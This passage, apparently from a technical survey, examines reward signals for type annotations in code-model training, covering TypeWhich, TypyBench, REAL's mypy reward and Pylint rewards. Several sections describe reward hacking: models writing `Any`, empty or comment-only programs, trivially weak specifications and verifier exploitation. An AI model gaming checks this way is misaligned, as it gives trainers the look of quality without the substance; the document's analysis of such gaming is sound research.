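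These weaknesses probably did little harm in OpenTau. The ranking can choose only among the annotations SantaCoder proposes, and SantaCoder learned from code written by people, who rarely write `any | string | number`. Training on the score would make high-scoring proposals more frequent. *Re:Form* (2025) reports a case of this with formal specifications, which state what a program must do in a form that a verifier can check by proof. A model rewarded whenever its specifications passed the verifier began to write ones so weak that they held trivially. Like `any`, these pass the check but constrain the program very little. *Re:Form* added a second reward based on which specifications are logically stronger than others.

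### Scoring against human annotations

The other way to catch trivial types is to compare them with a reference answer. In *TYPYBENCH*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the annotations from 50 well-annotated Python repositories and asked language models to restore them. They evaluated the results with two measures.

TypeSim compares each predicted type with the human-written one. For simple types, the score is the number of operations both types support divided by the number at least one supports, excluding operations that every Python object has. `int` and `float` have a similarity of 0.6, while `int` and `str` have a similarity of 0.06. For a type with contents, such as a list, TypeSim averages the similarity of the containers with that of the contents. `List` and `Sequence` have a similarity of 0.7, so `List[int]` against `Sequence[float]` scores (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65.

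Writing `Any` where the human wrote `str` scores 0, and `list[Any]` against `list[str]` scores 0.5, for the container alone.

TypeCheck is the number of mypy errors of five kinds, such as arguments of the wrong type. Four of the rows show why Dong and colleagues needed both measures:

| Annotator | Missing annotations | TypeSim | Errors per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 0.788 | 127.1 |
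| Human developers | (reference) | (reference) | 141.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8% | 0.363 | 187.5 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0.804 | 366.0 |

Llama-3-8B had the second-fewest errors of the nine models and the lowest TypeSim. It left out half of the annotations, and a missing annotation seldom causes an error. GPT-4o came closest to the human types but still made nearly twice as many errors as Llama-3-8B, because types that look right individually can conflict across files. The human annotations have errors too, so rewarding only error-free code would exclude much of the code that Dong and colleagues chose for its quality.

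Scoring against a reference answer prevents most of the tricks that raise a typedness score. `Any`, `object` and a wrong class name all score badly where the human wrote something else, and adding extra typed functions to a program doesn't help because the reference has no matching functions.

Scoring against human annotations also has drawbacks. People have to write the annotations, and any needless `Any` they include counts as correct. TypeSim is symmetric, so a model loses as much for improving on a vague human type as for weakening a precise one. Dong and colleagues also suggest that models may have memorised some answers, since average TypeSim was 0.705 on repositories from before 2024 and 0.649 on later ones.

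A reference fits only one program, which is the biggest obstacle to using one in a reward. In TypyBench the code is fixed and the model only adds types, but a model that solves a programming task writes its own functions and variables, and most of them will have no equivalent in the reference solution. A trainer could fix the names and parameters of the main functions in the task and compare only those types, but everything inside the functions would still need a score like typedness or type coverage.

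### Type-inference systems since OpenTau

OpenTau's results are three years old, and its model was small even then. Recent systems do much better, though most researchers now report matches with human types, so the figures aren't directly comparable with OpenTau's:

- Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *TypePro*, follow values from one function to another to give the model better context. They report exact matches for about 88% of annotations in a Python dataset and 86.6% in a TypeScript one.
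- Oh, Pradel and Oh (2026), in *Prompt Less, Infer More*, work out some types by static analysis and ask a language model for the rest. Their system, SALT, matched 93.1% of human annotations with GPT-5.5, on a sample of files from 12 TypyBench projects.
- Aman, Aman and colleagues (2026), in *Typify*, use no language model by default. On the Python dataset that TypePro used, their exact matches range from 38.4% for return types to 62.7% for variables. On a second Python dataset, they range from 18.5% for variables to 49.2% for function arguments. The tool falls back to `Any` where a program decides only at run time which module to load.

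PyTIR, described in *Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is the closest to OpenTau in its priorities. It runs mypy after each new annotation and sends any conflict error back to the model. If no proposed type passes within the allowed attempts, PyTIR writes `Any`. Like OpenTau, it puts the absence of errors above precision, but an unresolved conflict affects only one annotation rather than ruling out the whole candidate.

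This policy could have produced code full of `Any`. Sun and colleagues measured both errors and matches with human types on 12 repositories, and the matches improved:

| Version of PyTIR | Exact match | New mypy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 4,186 |
| With mypy feedback | 81% | 659 |
| With information about related code | 81% | 3,478 |
| With both | 84% | 554 |

Feedback from a type checker can help a model produce better types, at least when the model isn't trained on the number of errors. Of the 554 errors that remained, 543 were faulty assignments, a category that PyTIR ignores while it runs. Four of the most common kinds of error in older systems, all of which PyTIR checks, fell to zero.

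Some researchers combine several measures. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports both the share of snippets that pass mypy and how closely the types match human annotations. For old TypeScript projects, *AgenticTyper* (2026) proposes using type coverage, type checking and manual review, which would work without reference annotations.

To test how much a type checker catches, Oh and colleagues replaced each predicted annotation that differed from the developers' own with `Any` and ran Pyrefly again. In about 70% of cases the number of errors stayed the same, so the original prediction had not added any. They suggest that many of these types are plausible alternatives. Some surely are, but a wrong type that conflicts with no other code would give the same result, and a ranking by errors and then typedness can't distinguish the two. Of the 169 mistakes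 that SALT's static analysis made before it used a language model, 121 were types narrower than the developers had intended, and nearly all such types would have a perfect typedness of 0.

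## TypeWhich: when the most precise type is too narrow

A tool that only maximises precision can also produce overly narrow types. A type becomes more precise when a concrete type replaces an unknown one. In 2021, Phipps-Costin and colleagues presented TypeWhich, which uses a constraint solver to add types to untyped programs. It can't delete features or suppress errors, which rules out most ways of cheating. They still found that maximising precision can break working code, so they added a second mode that gives up some precision to stay compatible with existing callers.

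### Three functions that a precise type spoils

TypeWhich works on the gradually typed lambda calculus, a tiny language that researchers use to study gradual typing, with numbers, truth values and functions. Type annotations in this language affect how a program runs. If a value of unknown type reaches a parameter declared as an integer, the program checks the value and stops with an error if it isn't an integer.

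One problem case is a function that calls its argument in only one branch. In Python, it could look like this:

```python
def apply_if(ready, f):
    if ready:
        return f(10)
    return 0

apply_if(True, abs)
apply_if(False, None)
```

Both calls work. The body passes a number to `f`, so a precise type that suits the body is `Callable[[int], int]`, a function from integers to integers. But with that annotation, a type checker rejects the second call because `None` isn't a function. If the annotation also allows `None`, mypy rejects `f(10)` because it can't infer that `f` is a function whenever `ready` is true.

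A function that returns its argument has a different problem:

```python
def try_out(f):
    f(5)
    return f

show = try_out(str)
show("ready")
```

Inside `try_out`, `f` receives only numbers. If a tool therefore declares both the parameter and the result as `Callable[[int], str]`, the caller may use `show` only on numbers, even though `str` accepts anything.

The simplest case is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives:

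```python
def same(x: int) -> int:
    return x
```

The body type checks, and `int` is more precise than `Any`, but `same("hello")` is now an error. If the string is passed as an `Any`, the checker misses the error, and in TypeWhich's language the program fails when it runs. Python can solve this with a type variable. In `def same[T](x: T) -> T`, the result has the same type as the argument. The basic lambda calculus has no type variables, so a tool has to choose between a type that is too narrow and one that checks nothing.

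### Migration, safe migration and callers

Phipps-Costin and colleagues use three definitions to separate these cases. In slightly simplified form, with E for the original program and E′ for the version with more types, they are:

- E′ is a type migration of E if E ⊑ E′ and E′ type checks.
- The migration is safe if, whenever E runs and gives a value v, E′ gives a value v′ with v ⊑ v′. (If the value is a function, the two may differ in their annotations.)
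- The migration is context-restricted if the same holds inside a chosen set of surrounding programs. Writing C[E] for the program that results from putting E into the gap in C, whenever C[E] gives v, C[E′] must give v′ with v ⊑ v′.

The identity function shows why safety is not enough. A program that consists only of `same` evaluates to a function, and so does the version with the more precise annotation `int`. The migration is therefore safe by the second definition, but it fails the third if the set includes a program that calls `same("hello")`. If every caller passes a number, `int` is fine. Nobody can tell from the function alone whether its type is too narrow, and a typing score is usually computed from little more than the function.

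### The most precise version may not exist

*What is Decidable about Gradual Types?* (Migeed and Palsberg, 2020) studies what maximising precision would involve. It calls a migration maximal if no further improvement to it would type check. *Theory and Applications for Gradual Type Migration* (Mahmoud, 2023), a dissertation that includes this research, works through several small programs.

The identity function has infinitely many migrations. `int` and `bool` are both maximal, and precision gives no reason to prefer either. Mahmoud's tool assigns `int`. An earlier tool by Campora, Chen and colleagues (2018), described in *Migrating Gradual Types*, is meant to make programs "as static as possible" but leaves the identity function's type unknown. Of the nine benchmarks for which Mahmoud's tool found a maximal version, the older tool gave a less precise type for six. Mahmoud treats this as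 a weakness, which it is if precision is the goal. For the identity function, though, only the older tool's type accepts every caller.

A function that applies its argument to itself, `x(x)`, has no maximal version. In TypeScript, `x` could have the type `(f: any) => number`. Replacing the `any` with a copy of the whole type gives `(f: (g: any) => number) => number`, which is more precise and still type checks, and the step can be repeated indefinitely. Counting only this parameter, OpenTau's typedness score would fall from 250 to 167 to 125 and never reach zero. A model rewarded for lowering that score would gain a little from each added layer, even though each layer makes the type harder to read.

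One of Mahmoud's maximal migrations makes a function useless. In Python, it corresponds to this:

```python
def h(x: Any) -> Any:
    def constant(y: int) -> Any:
        return x
    return constant(x)(x)
```

Without the `int`, `h(str)` works because `constant(str)` returns `str` and the last step calls `str(str)`. In a language that enforces annotations, `h(str)` fails because `str` is not an integer. `h(5)` gets past `constant` and then fails because 5 is not a function. No value in the lambda calculus is both an integer and a function, so every call fails. The type checker still accepts the function because `x` is `Any`.

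Finding a maximal version can also take a long time. Migeed and Palsberg proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. Mahmoud's dissertation leaves open whether any algorithm can always decide this question. Checking whether a program allows any improvement is much easier and takes time proportional to at most the square of the program's size.

### Precise types first, then a compatible interface

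TypeWhich avoids a search through all possible types by translating the problem for a MaxSMT solver, a general-purpose program that satisfies every hard constraint it receives and as many soft ones as it can:

1. TypeWhich represents each type it has to find with a variable.
2. The typing rules become hard constraints. For example, whatever a program adds to a number must be an integer or unknown.
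3. Each place where a value might have to change between an unknown and a concrete type gets a soft constraint, which the solver satisfies if no change is necessary there.

The result needs as few such conversions as possible, which usually makes it precise. For compatibility, TypeWhich then solves the problem a second time. It takes the type that the first solution gives to the whole program, gives the unknown type to the parts that outside callers supply, and solves for the best types with this constraint. The first solution is necessary because it determines the shape of the interface, such as how many arguments it takes.

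For example, take this function and suppose that multiplication works only on integers, as in the lambda calculus:

```python
def cost(n):
    def double(m):
        return m * 2
    return double(n) + double(1)
```

| Type of | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| `n`, which callers supply | `int` | `Any` |
| `m`, inside the function | `int` | `int` |
| the result of `cost` | `int` | `int` |

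Only the type exposed to outside callers changes, so the inner function, which they can't reach, keeps its precise type. For `same`, the second stage gives both the parameter and the result the type `Any`.

`Any` is a crude way to accept every caller, because it also accepts calls that can never work, such as `cost("hello")`. The compatible version of `cost` would get a worse score than the precise one on both mypy's coverage and OpenTau's typedness, even though the precise version is better only if every caller knows the type of the value they pass.

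Phipps-Costin and colleagues compared TypeWhich with four earlier tools on 22 small programs, some from earlier papers and some they wrote as challenges. They assessed precision, whether a migrated program failed with a new error when it ran, and whether its functions were still usable. They also tried TypeWhich on benchmarks for Grift, a research language built on the same calculus, and it recovered all the human-written annotations in every program but one. Those benchmarks are complete programs, so the solver can account for every caller, and the most precise type that fits all of them is often the one a person would write.

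The 22 programs show that precision and compatibility can conflict, but they are far too small and artificial to show how often such conflicts occur in real software. The researchers also did not prove that the two-stage method always gives a context-restricted migration.

### Needlessly narrow types in everyday code

In Python and TypeScript, the choice is usually between two concrete types rather than a concrete type and `Any`. *Python type annotation specificity*, a typing tip, gives the typical example of a function that sums the items in a list.

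```python
def sum_of_elements(elements: list[int]) -> int:
    total = 0
    for n in elements:
        total += n
    return total
```

mypy rejects the call `sum_of_elements((9, 9))`, because `(9, 9)` is a tuple, although the function would return 18. With `Iterable[int]`, which covers everything a program can loop over, mypy accepts the call. Precision doesn't rank `list[int]` above `Iterable[int]`, since neither contains an unknown part, and both get full marks on every typing score described so far.

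A typing score therefore doesn't push a model towards the narrow type, but the type checker does. A narrower parameter type never makes the body of a function harder to check, and it often removes an error. This function charges for shipping to two countries:

```python
def fee(country: Literal["DE", "FR"]) -> int:
    if country == "DE":
        return 5
    if country == "FR":
        return 7
```

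The type `Literal["DE", "FR"]` allows only those two strings. With `country: str`, mypy would report a missing return statement, because the function returns `None` for any other country. With the literal type, the function handles every allowed value, so mypy reports nothing. If a task's visible tests use only Germany and France, a model could copy the two codes into the signature and get full marks for tests, errors and typing. Literal types are good practice when the list is complete, as for the days of the week.

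Long unions are another sign that a type comes from examples. *Getting Python Types Right with RightTyper* (2025) describes tools that run a program, record the types of its values and write annotations from them. If an addition function has received two numbers in one call and two strings in another, the simplest annotation is `float | str` for each parameter. This annotation excludes lists, which Python can also add, and lets a caller add a number to a string. RightTyper looks for such patterns and uses a type variable instead, so that both arguments must have the same type.

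SALT, the annotation system from the previous section, narrows some types on purpose. If a function passes its parameter `path` to Python's `open`, `path` could be text, bytes or a path object. When the only call in the project passes text, SALT infers `str`, because Oh and colleagues consider the broader type of little practical use. The type checker would then report an error if a later caller passed a path object.

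Of the 121 overly narrow types that SALT's static analysis produced, only 50 were parameter types. One was for the border style in a public class for drawing tables. The project itself passed only strings, but the developers also wanted to accept style objects from other people's code. The other 71 were return types, such as `list` where the developers had written `Sequence`. These seldom harm callers, because a list works wherever a sequence is required. They mostly restrict the maintainers, who can't later return a tuple without breaking code that relied on getting a list. Python's *Typing Best Practices* recommends concrete return types and general parameter types. A penalty for narrowness should therefore mainly apply to parameters.

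Models also choose types that are too broad. The language models in *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* sometimes fell back on `Dict[Any, Any]` when the code was unfamiliar. A penalty for `Any` would discourage that, but a model could avoid the penalty by guessing a narrow type.

A narrow type does less damage in TypeScript and Python than in TypeWhich's lambda calculus, because the TypeScript compiler erases types before a program runs and Python ignores annotations by default. Programmers can add run-time checks with libraries such as beartype, according to se-for-sci's *Static Typing*, and a narrow type would then stop the program as it does in the lambda calculus. Without such checks, the program still runs, but the type checker rejects calls that would have worked, and the signature misleads readers. Programmers may respond with a cast or a suppression comment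 where they call the function, so a narrow type in one file can lead to escape hatches in others.

### Detecting needless narrowness

Several tools for other languages check whether a wider type would do:

- For C#, JetBrains' *Code inspection* (2026) describes a warning about parameters with a needlessly specific class. In its example, a method takes a `Foo` but only calls `Run`, which the more general `IFoo` also has, so the tool offers to change the type.
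- For Java, IntelliJ IDEA has a similar check, JetBrains' *Type may be weakened*, which by default suggests only interfaces. SonarSource's *Method parameters should be declared with base types* is a rule with the same purpose.
- For Rust, the linter Clippy reports parameters of type `&Vec` or `&String`, because the more general `&[T]` or `&str` usually suffices. The narrow types make a function "less useful for no benefit", according to Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.PTR_ARG*, a copy of Clippy's documentation.

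Python and TypeScript seem to have no widely used equivalent, but a trainer could build one. For each parameter, a script would try wider types, such as `Sequence[int]`, `Iterable[int]` and `object` in place of `list[int]`, and run mypy after each change. In `sum_of_elements`, `Sequence[int]` and `Iterable[int]` cause no errors but `object` does, so `Iterable[int]` is the widest of these types that works. This takes a few extra mypy runs per parameter, which is practical for short programs.

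The widening test makes mistakes in both directions. This function calculates each amount's share of the total:

```python
def shares(amounts: list[int]) -> list[float]:
    total = sum(amounts)
    return [a / total for a in amounts]
```

mypy would also accept `Iterable[int]` here. But some iterables, such as generators, allow only one pass, which `sum` would use up. The function would then return an empty list without any error. `Sequence[int]` would be a better choice.

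A trainer could instead write hidden callers, which are typed calls that the model never sees, and run the type checker on them together with the model's code. This is close to the idea of a context-restricted migration, with the hidden callers as the set of contexts. The two methods give quite different results on the functions above:

| Function and parameter type | Widening test | Hidden callers |
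|---|---|---|
| `sum_of_elements`, `list[int]` | suggests `Iterable[int]` | a tuple reveals the problem |
| `shares`, `list[int]` | suggests `Iterable[int]`, which is too wide | a tuple reveals the problem |
| `same`, `int` | finds nothing | a string reveals the problem |
| `fee`, `Literal["DE", "FR"]` | finds nothing | a variable of type `str` reveals the problem |

The widening test misses `same` because widening only the parameter causes an error, since the function would then return an `object` when its declared return type is `int`. It misses `fee` because a wider type brings back mypy's missing-return error. That error is correct, but under the test it counts as evidence that the narrow type was necessary.

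Hidden callers alone would reward `Any`, which accepts them all. The set should therefore include some calls that the type checker ought to reject:

```python
sum_of_elements((9, 9))
sum_of_elements({4, 5})
sum_of_elements("99")  # type: ignore[arg-type]
```

If the parameter has the type `Iterable[int]`, the last call is an error and the comment suppresses it. If the parameter is `Any`, there is no error to suppress, and mypy reports the comment as unused under `--warn-unused-ignores`. TypeScript's `@ts-expect-error` works the same way.

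Comparison with human annotations, as in TypyBench, needs no extra callers, but people don't always choose the wider type. In one example from Oh and colleagues, a function only loops over its parameter. The coding assistant Aider typed the parameter as `Sequence[ModelField]`, but the developers had written `list[ModelField]`, so the evaluation marked the more general answer as wrong. In contrast, in an example from Yee and Guha, the human had written the more general type, `Uint8Array`, and a model wrote `Buffer`, a type from the Node.js library. The compiler accepted `Buffer`, and only the comparison with the human annotation revealed the difference.

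Developers also disagree about how general a type should be. In the Python forum thread *Typing recommendation*, one commenter calls accepting general types and returning concrete ones a good rule of thumb, but warns that following it rigidly makes interfaces needlessly difficult. Whoever writes the hidden callers therefore has to decide, for each task, which arguments the function should accept. The task description should state that decision, since otherwise the reward would penalise a model for failing to meet a requirement it was not given.

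## REAL: reinforcement learning with mypy as part of the reward

OpenTau and TypeWhich add types to existing programs, and neither trains a model on how good those types are. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write Python with a reward that depends partly on whether mypy accepts the code. Their system, REAL, seems to be the published training run closest to a reward for strong typing. But it rewards programs for having no mypy errors, which is easier with `Any`, rather than for how much of the program has types.

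### How the reward works

REAL gives each program two scores. The quality score is 1 if the checker finds no fault and 0 otherwise. The test score is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The reward combines them:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × tests

A program that does not run, because of a syntax error or a crash, gets −1 instead. Yao and colleagues give no number for α, but they describe the two scores as averaged in the caption of their overview diagram, which would make α 0.5. The table below uses that value and assumes that mypy rejects missing annotations but accepts an explicit `Any`, as it does in strict mode.

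| Program | Quality | Tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, with precise types | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| correct, with `Any` for every type | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| correct, with functions but no annotations | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| annotated, but fails every test | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| crashes | none | none | −1 |

Precise types get no more reward than `Any`, and an empty program gets as much as a correct one without annotations. The empty program never gets the highest reward, but it may be the safest choice for a weak model because crashes are penalized. Suppose an attempt would satisfy mypy and pass a fifth of the tests, but has a probability p of crashing. Its expected reward is 0.6 × (1 − p) − p, which falls below the empty program's 0.5 once p exceeds about 6%. A trainer could remove this incentive by giving empty programs −1 as well.

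The quality score is all or nothing, so a program with one missing annotation in twenty functions scores the same as a program with no annotations. A coverage metric would reward partial progress. REAL did not need one because its models already satisfied the checker in 14% to 22% of cases before training, which gave the algorithm some successes to reinforce.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used PPO, an algorithm that has a second model predict the reward and reinforces programs that do better than predicted. The problems came from APPS, a large collection of coding exercises. After filtering, 2,038 were left for training and 519 for testing. The solutions average 152 tokens, or perhaps fifteen lines, and exercises this short seldom involve the untyped libraries and outside data that make `Any` hard to avoid.

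### Results on 519 problems

Yao and colleagues also trained each model on the test score alone and on the quality score alone:

| Model | Reward | Passes tests | Passes mypy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | no training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B | tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B | mypy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B | both (REAL) | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3B | no training | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
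| 3B | tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| 3B | mypy only | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
| 3B | both (REAL) | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
| 7B | no training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B | tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B | mypy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B | both (REAL) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training with the combined reward raised the share of the 7B model's programs that passed both checks from 10.8% to 62.0%. Asking the untrained model for maintainable code in the prompt raised the share to only 16.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on maintainable solutions raised it to 46.6%, but the share of problems on which the model passed the tests fell from 59.0% to 52.6%.

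Rewarding only passing tests barely changed how often the 3B and 7B models' code passed mypy. This fits the earlier argument that tests don't reward a model for writing annotations. Adding mypy to the reward reduced correctness little or not at all. The 7B model solved 346 problems with or without it, the 3B model solved three fewer with it, and the 0.5B model solved 29 more.

Most of the 7B model's gain came from the quality score. Training on mypy alone brought the share that passed both checks to 54.1%, and including the tests added another eight points. The untrained model could apparently write code that mypy accepts but seldom annotated it. REAL therefore shows that a reward can teach a model to annotate short programs, which is easier than teaching it to find a precise type where `Any` is the obvious alternative.

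Leaving a property out of the reward can do more harm when the model has more of that property before training. REAL also covers security, with detectors that Yao and colleagues wrote themselves. One of their test sets, SafeSQL, requires database queries that a malicious user cannot alter. The share of the 7B model's programs that met this requirement fell from 88.2% before training to 5.9% after training with a reward based only on tests.

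### Empty and trivial programs

Yao and colleagues combined the two scores because, in early experiments with the quality score alone, the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, in which the checker found no faults. This happened on PurpleLLaMA, a dataset for testing whether models write secure code. The checker there presumably detected security holes, not type errors, so this result is not direct evidence about mypy.

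The runs with mypy alone give better evidence, and they show a collapse only in the smallest model. Of the 0.5B model's 519 programs, 518 passed mypy and 23 passed their tests. Yao and colleagues do not describe the 495 programs that passed only mypy. They may have been empty, or they may have looked like this:

```python
def solve(n: int) -> int:
    return 0
```

The 7B model's test results fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%, a loss of 13 problems that could be chance. Model size made a similar difference on SecCodePLT+, another security test set. Training on the quality score alone cut the 0.5B model's test results there from 12.8% to 7.3% and the 3B model's from 28.0% to 15.9%, but the 7B model's rose from 29.9% to 34.1%.

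A likely reason is that an empty program and a full solution get the same quality score if mypy accepts both. The reward therefore favours the empty program only over solutions that mypy rejects. A 7B model can usually fix a rejected solution by adding annotations. A 0.5B model risks a type error with each line it adds, so shorter code is safer. If this explanation is right, trivial code could return in large models whenever the checker becomes hard to satisfy, for example if a trainer forbids `Any` in tasks that read untyped data.

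Empty code scores well on many other measures of quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, cites a case in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a formula based on length and complexity. mypy's coverage figure has the same flaw, since it stays at 100% when there is nothing to count. The usual remedy is to reward passing tests as well, as REAL does. *Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO* (2026), the software company nilenso's account of its own training run, describes a reward that gave partial credit for type checking, compiling and passing tests, and also penalised degenerate answers directly.

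### What a pass from mypy leaves open

Whether REAL's programs are well typed depends on mypy's settings, which the paper does not list. Its one example of mypy's output gives a partial answer. The example is a function that converts temperatures, and it begins like this:

```python
def foo(T: str, from_scale: str, to_scale: str):
```

mypy reports that the return type is missing, under the error code `no-untyped-def`, and that the function does arithmetic on a string. The message about the return type appears only with `--disallow-untyped-defs` or `--disallow-incomplete-defs`, so at least one of them was on. If it was only the second, a model could have passed by leaving out every annotation. That seems unlikely, because mypy would then have skipped most of the untrained models' functions and accepted their programs, whereas it rejected 78% to 86% of them. Yao and colleagues also mention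 detecting unreachable code, for which mypy needs `--warn-unreachable`, an option outside strict mode.

None of these flags reports an explicit `Any`. A model could repair the first line in either of these ways:

```python
def foo(T: float, from_scale: str, to_scale: str) -> float | None:
def foo(T: Any, from_scale: str, to_scale: str) -> Any:
```

Both get a quality score of 1, and both pass the tests if the tests supply numbers. A reader can learn from the first what the function accepts and that it may return nothing.

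Yao and colleagues do not report how often the trained models wrote `Any`. A pass rate of 92.3% is possible with good types or with `Any` in every signature. The models seem unlikely to have used `Any` everywhere, because coding exercises deal mostly with numbers, strings and lists, and a model trained on a lot of typed Python will usually write `int` for a number. But the reward did not favor `int` over `Any`, and where the right type was hard to find, `Any` was less likely to cause a mypy error.

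Models could also pass without writing any types. The rules about missing annotations apply only to functions, so mypy accepts this solution to an exercise about adding the numbers from 1 to n:

```python
n = int(input())
print(n * (n + 1) // 2)
```

That is fine for two lines, but in a longer program a model could avoid annotations by writing everything at the top level, which would be harder to maintain than unannotated functions. Suppression comments would also work unless the trainer removed them before running mypy, and the paper describes no such step.

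These questions would be easy to settle. Someone could run mypy's Any-expression report on the 519 programs from before and after training, and separately count the suppression comments and the functions with and without annotations.

There seems to be no published training run that rewards type coverage, or a low share of `Any`, directly. A few come near it:

- *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) merges the results of mypy, Pylint and several other tools, along with many custom checks, into one quality score. In a sum like this, a model can make up for weak typing with tidier code elsewhere.
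- *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) includes warnings from Ruff, a linter that looks for common mistakes and security risks but does not check types.
- nilenso's run rewards code that type checks, but OCaml works out the types in a program by itself and has no everyday counterpart to `Any`, so the model had little opportunity to switch the checker off.

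### Pylint as the whole reward

REAL's 7B model kept solving problems when only mypy determined its reward. Ouyang and colleagues found the same with Pylint, on two models of about the same size. Their reward is the Pylint score (0 to 10) divided by ten, and it applies only to code that parses. Because the score is continuous, fixing one fault out of five raises the reward. Pylint doesn't require type annotations by default.

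DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a masked program and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python exercises) and the harder LiveCodeBench. A task counts as solved only if three programs in a row pass all its tests.

| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
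|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder | any code at all | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| DiffuCoder | Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| DiffuCoder | tests, any code, valid syntax and Pylint | 54.1 | 60.1 | 10.8 |
| Dream-Coder | tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder | any code at all | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Dream-Coder | Pylint | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Dream-Coder | tests, any code, valid syntax and Pylint | 70.3 | 60.8 | 3.9 |

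Most of Pylint's large lead over tests for DiffuCoder on HumanEval seems to reflect how poorly training on tests worked for this model. A reward that only checked whether the answer contained some code gave 65.2%, and the Pylint reward gave only about two points more, or three of the 164 exercises. Ouyang and colleagues give no results for the models before this training, so the figures do not show whether Pylint improved DiffuCoder or only harmed it less than tests did. Each figure comes from a single training run, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

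Pylint also made each round of generating and scoring programs about 9% faster, because the trainer did not have to run any tests.

DiffuCoder's result on LiveCodeBench fell from 14.9% to 10.8% when the reward included Pylint and the two checks for code and valid syntax as well as tests. Ouyang and colleagues observed that the total reward rose during training mainly because the models quickly satisfied the easy parts, while the test score hardly moved. They recommend choosing weights so that the easy parts do not outweigh the tests. Masud and colleagues give similar advice for rewards based on similarity to a reference or on the model's reasoning, which they would use only to supplement test results that are too sparse to learn from.

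REAL's 7B model did no worse when mypy was added to the tests. The two results need not conflict, because REAL added one component rather than three, and its 7B model could already solve 59% of its problems at the start, so it could learn plenty from the test score. However, Yao and colleagues saw the quality score level off before the test score in their security runs. In their example from SafeSQL, the model first learned to write a safe query that returned the wrong rows, and later one that returned the right rows.

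### Measuring with something other than the reward

Ouyang and colleagues could tell whether the Pylint reward helped because they evaluated the models with tests, which were not part of that reward. Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same checker that supplied the quality score, a weakness that Kadam also points out. A high mypy pass rate after training on mypy shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence of better code. For example, without the tests, the 99.8% mypy pass rate of the 0.5B model trained on mypy alone would have looked like a success.

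The same problem affects one of REAL's security comparisons. Yao and colleagues trained the 7B model on SecCodePLT+ with either their own detector or a set of security tests as the quality score. The detector then classified 82.9% of programs as secure after training on the detector, and 47.0% after training on the tests. A large advantage was expected, because one model had trained on the detector used to score both. The results on the ordinary tests are more informative, and the model trained on the detector also passed more of those, 75.6% against 63.4%.

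*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an extreme case of a reward rising while the real objective falls. During training with GRPO, the share of answers that an automatic verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. More than half of the starting model's accepted answers were already wrong, so a model that exploited the verifier less at the start might not have deteriorated as fast.

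Few researchers guard against this. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality other than the one the method was meant to improve. Kadam found some form of gaming in every family of methods that optimise a single automatic signal. In one study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyser CodeQL. Kadam wrote the review alone and used language models to select studies and extract their data. A second person who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the extracted entries, which is good enough for a broad pattern.

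### Best-of-n and Kadam's re-evaluation

Kadam also ran ten methods on the same models and tasks, and compared each with best-of-n sampling, which generates n programs and keeps the best one. In Kadam's version, a script discards programs that fail the example tests in the task description, then picks the one with the fewest static analyser warnings, weighted by severity.

This is a fairer comparison than a single program, because many methods call the model several times, and several attempts help even if the method adds nothing. Before REAL's training, the 7B model's programs passed both the tests and mypy 10.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of four would pass both checks in about 37% of cases (1 − 0.892⁴), and at least one of sixteen in about 84%. The true figures would be lower, because some problems are beyond the model and it tends to leave out annotations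 every time. Yao and colleagues did not compare REAL with best-of-n, but four attempts could hardly have matched the 62.0% that REAL reached with one program per problem.

Two of Kadam's methods bear directly on typing rewards. The first is an analyser loop, which runs Pylint and two security tools on a program, sends up to three warnings back to the model, and keeps the revision if it passes the example tests and has fewer warnings. The second is reinforcement learning with a reward modelled on REAL's, for passing tests and having no warnings from the same tools. Neither method used mypy. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with a budget of four calls for everything except the single program:

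| Method | Analyser warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

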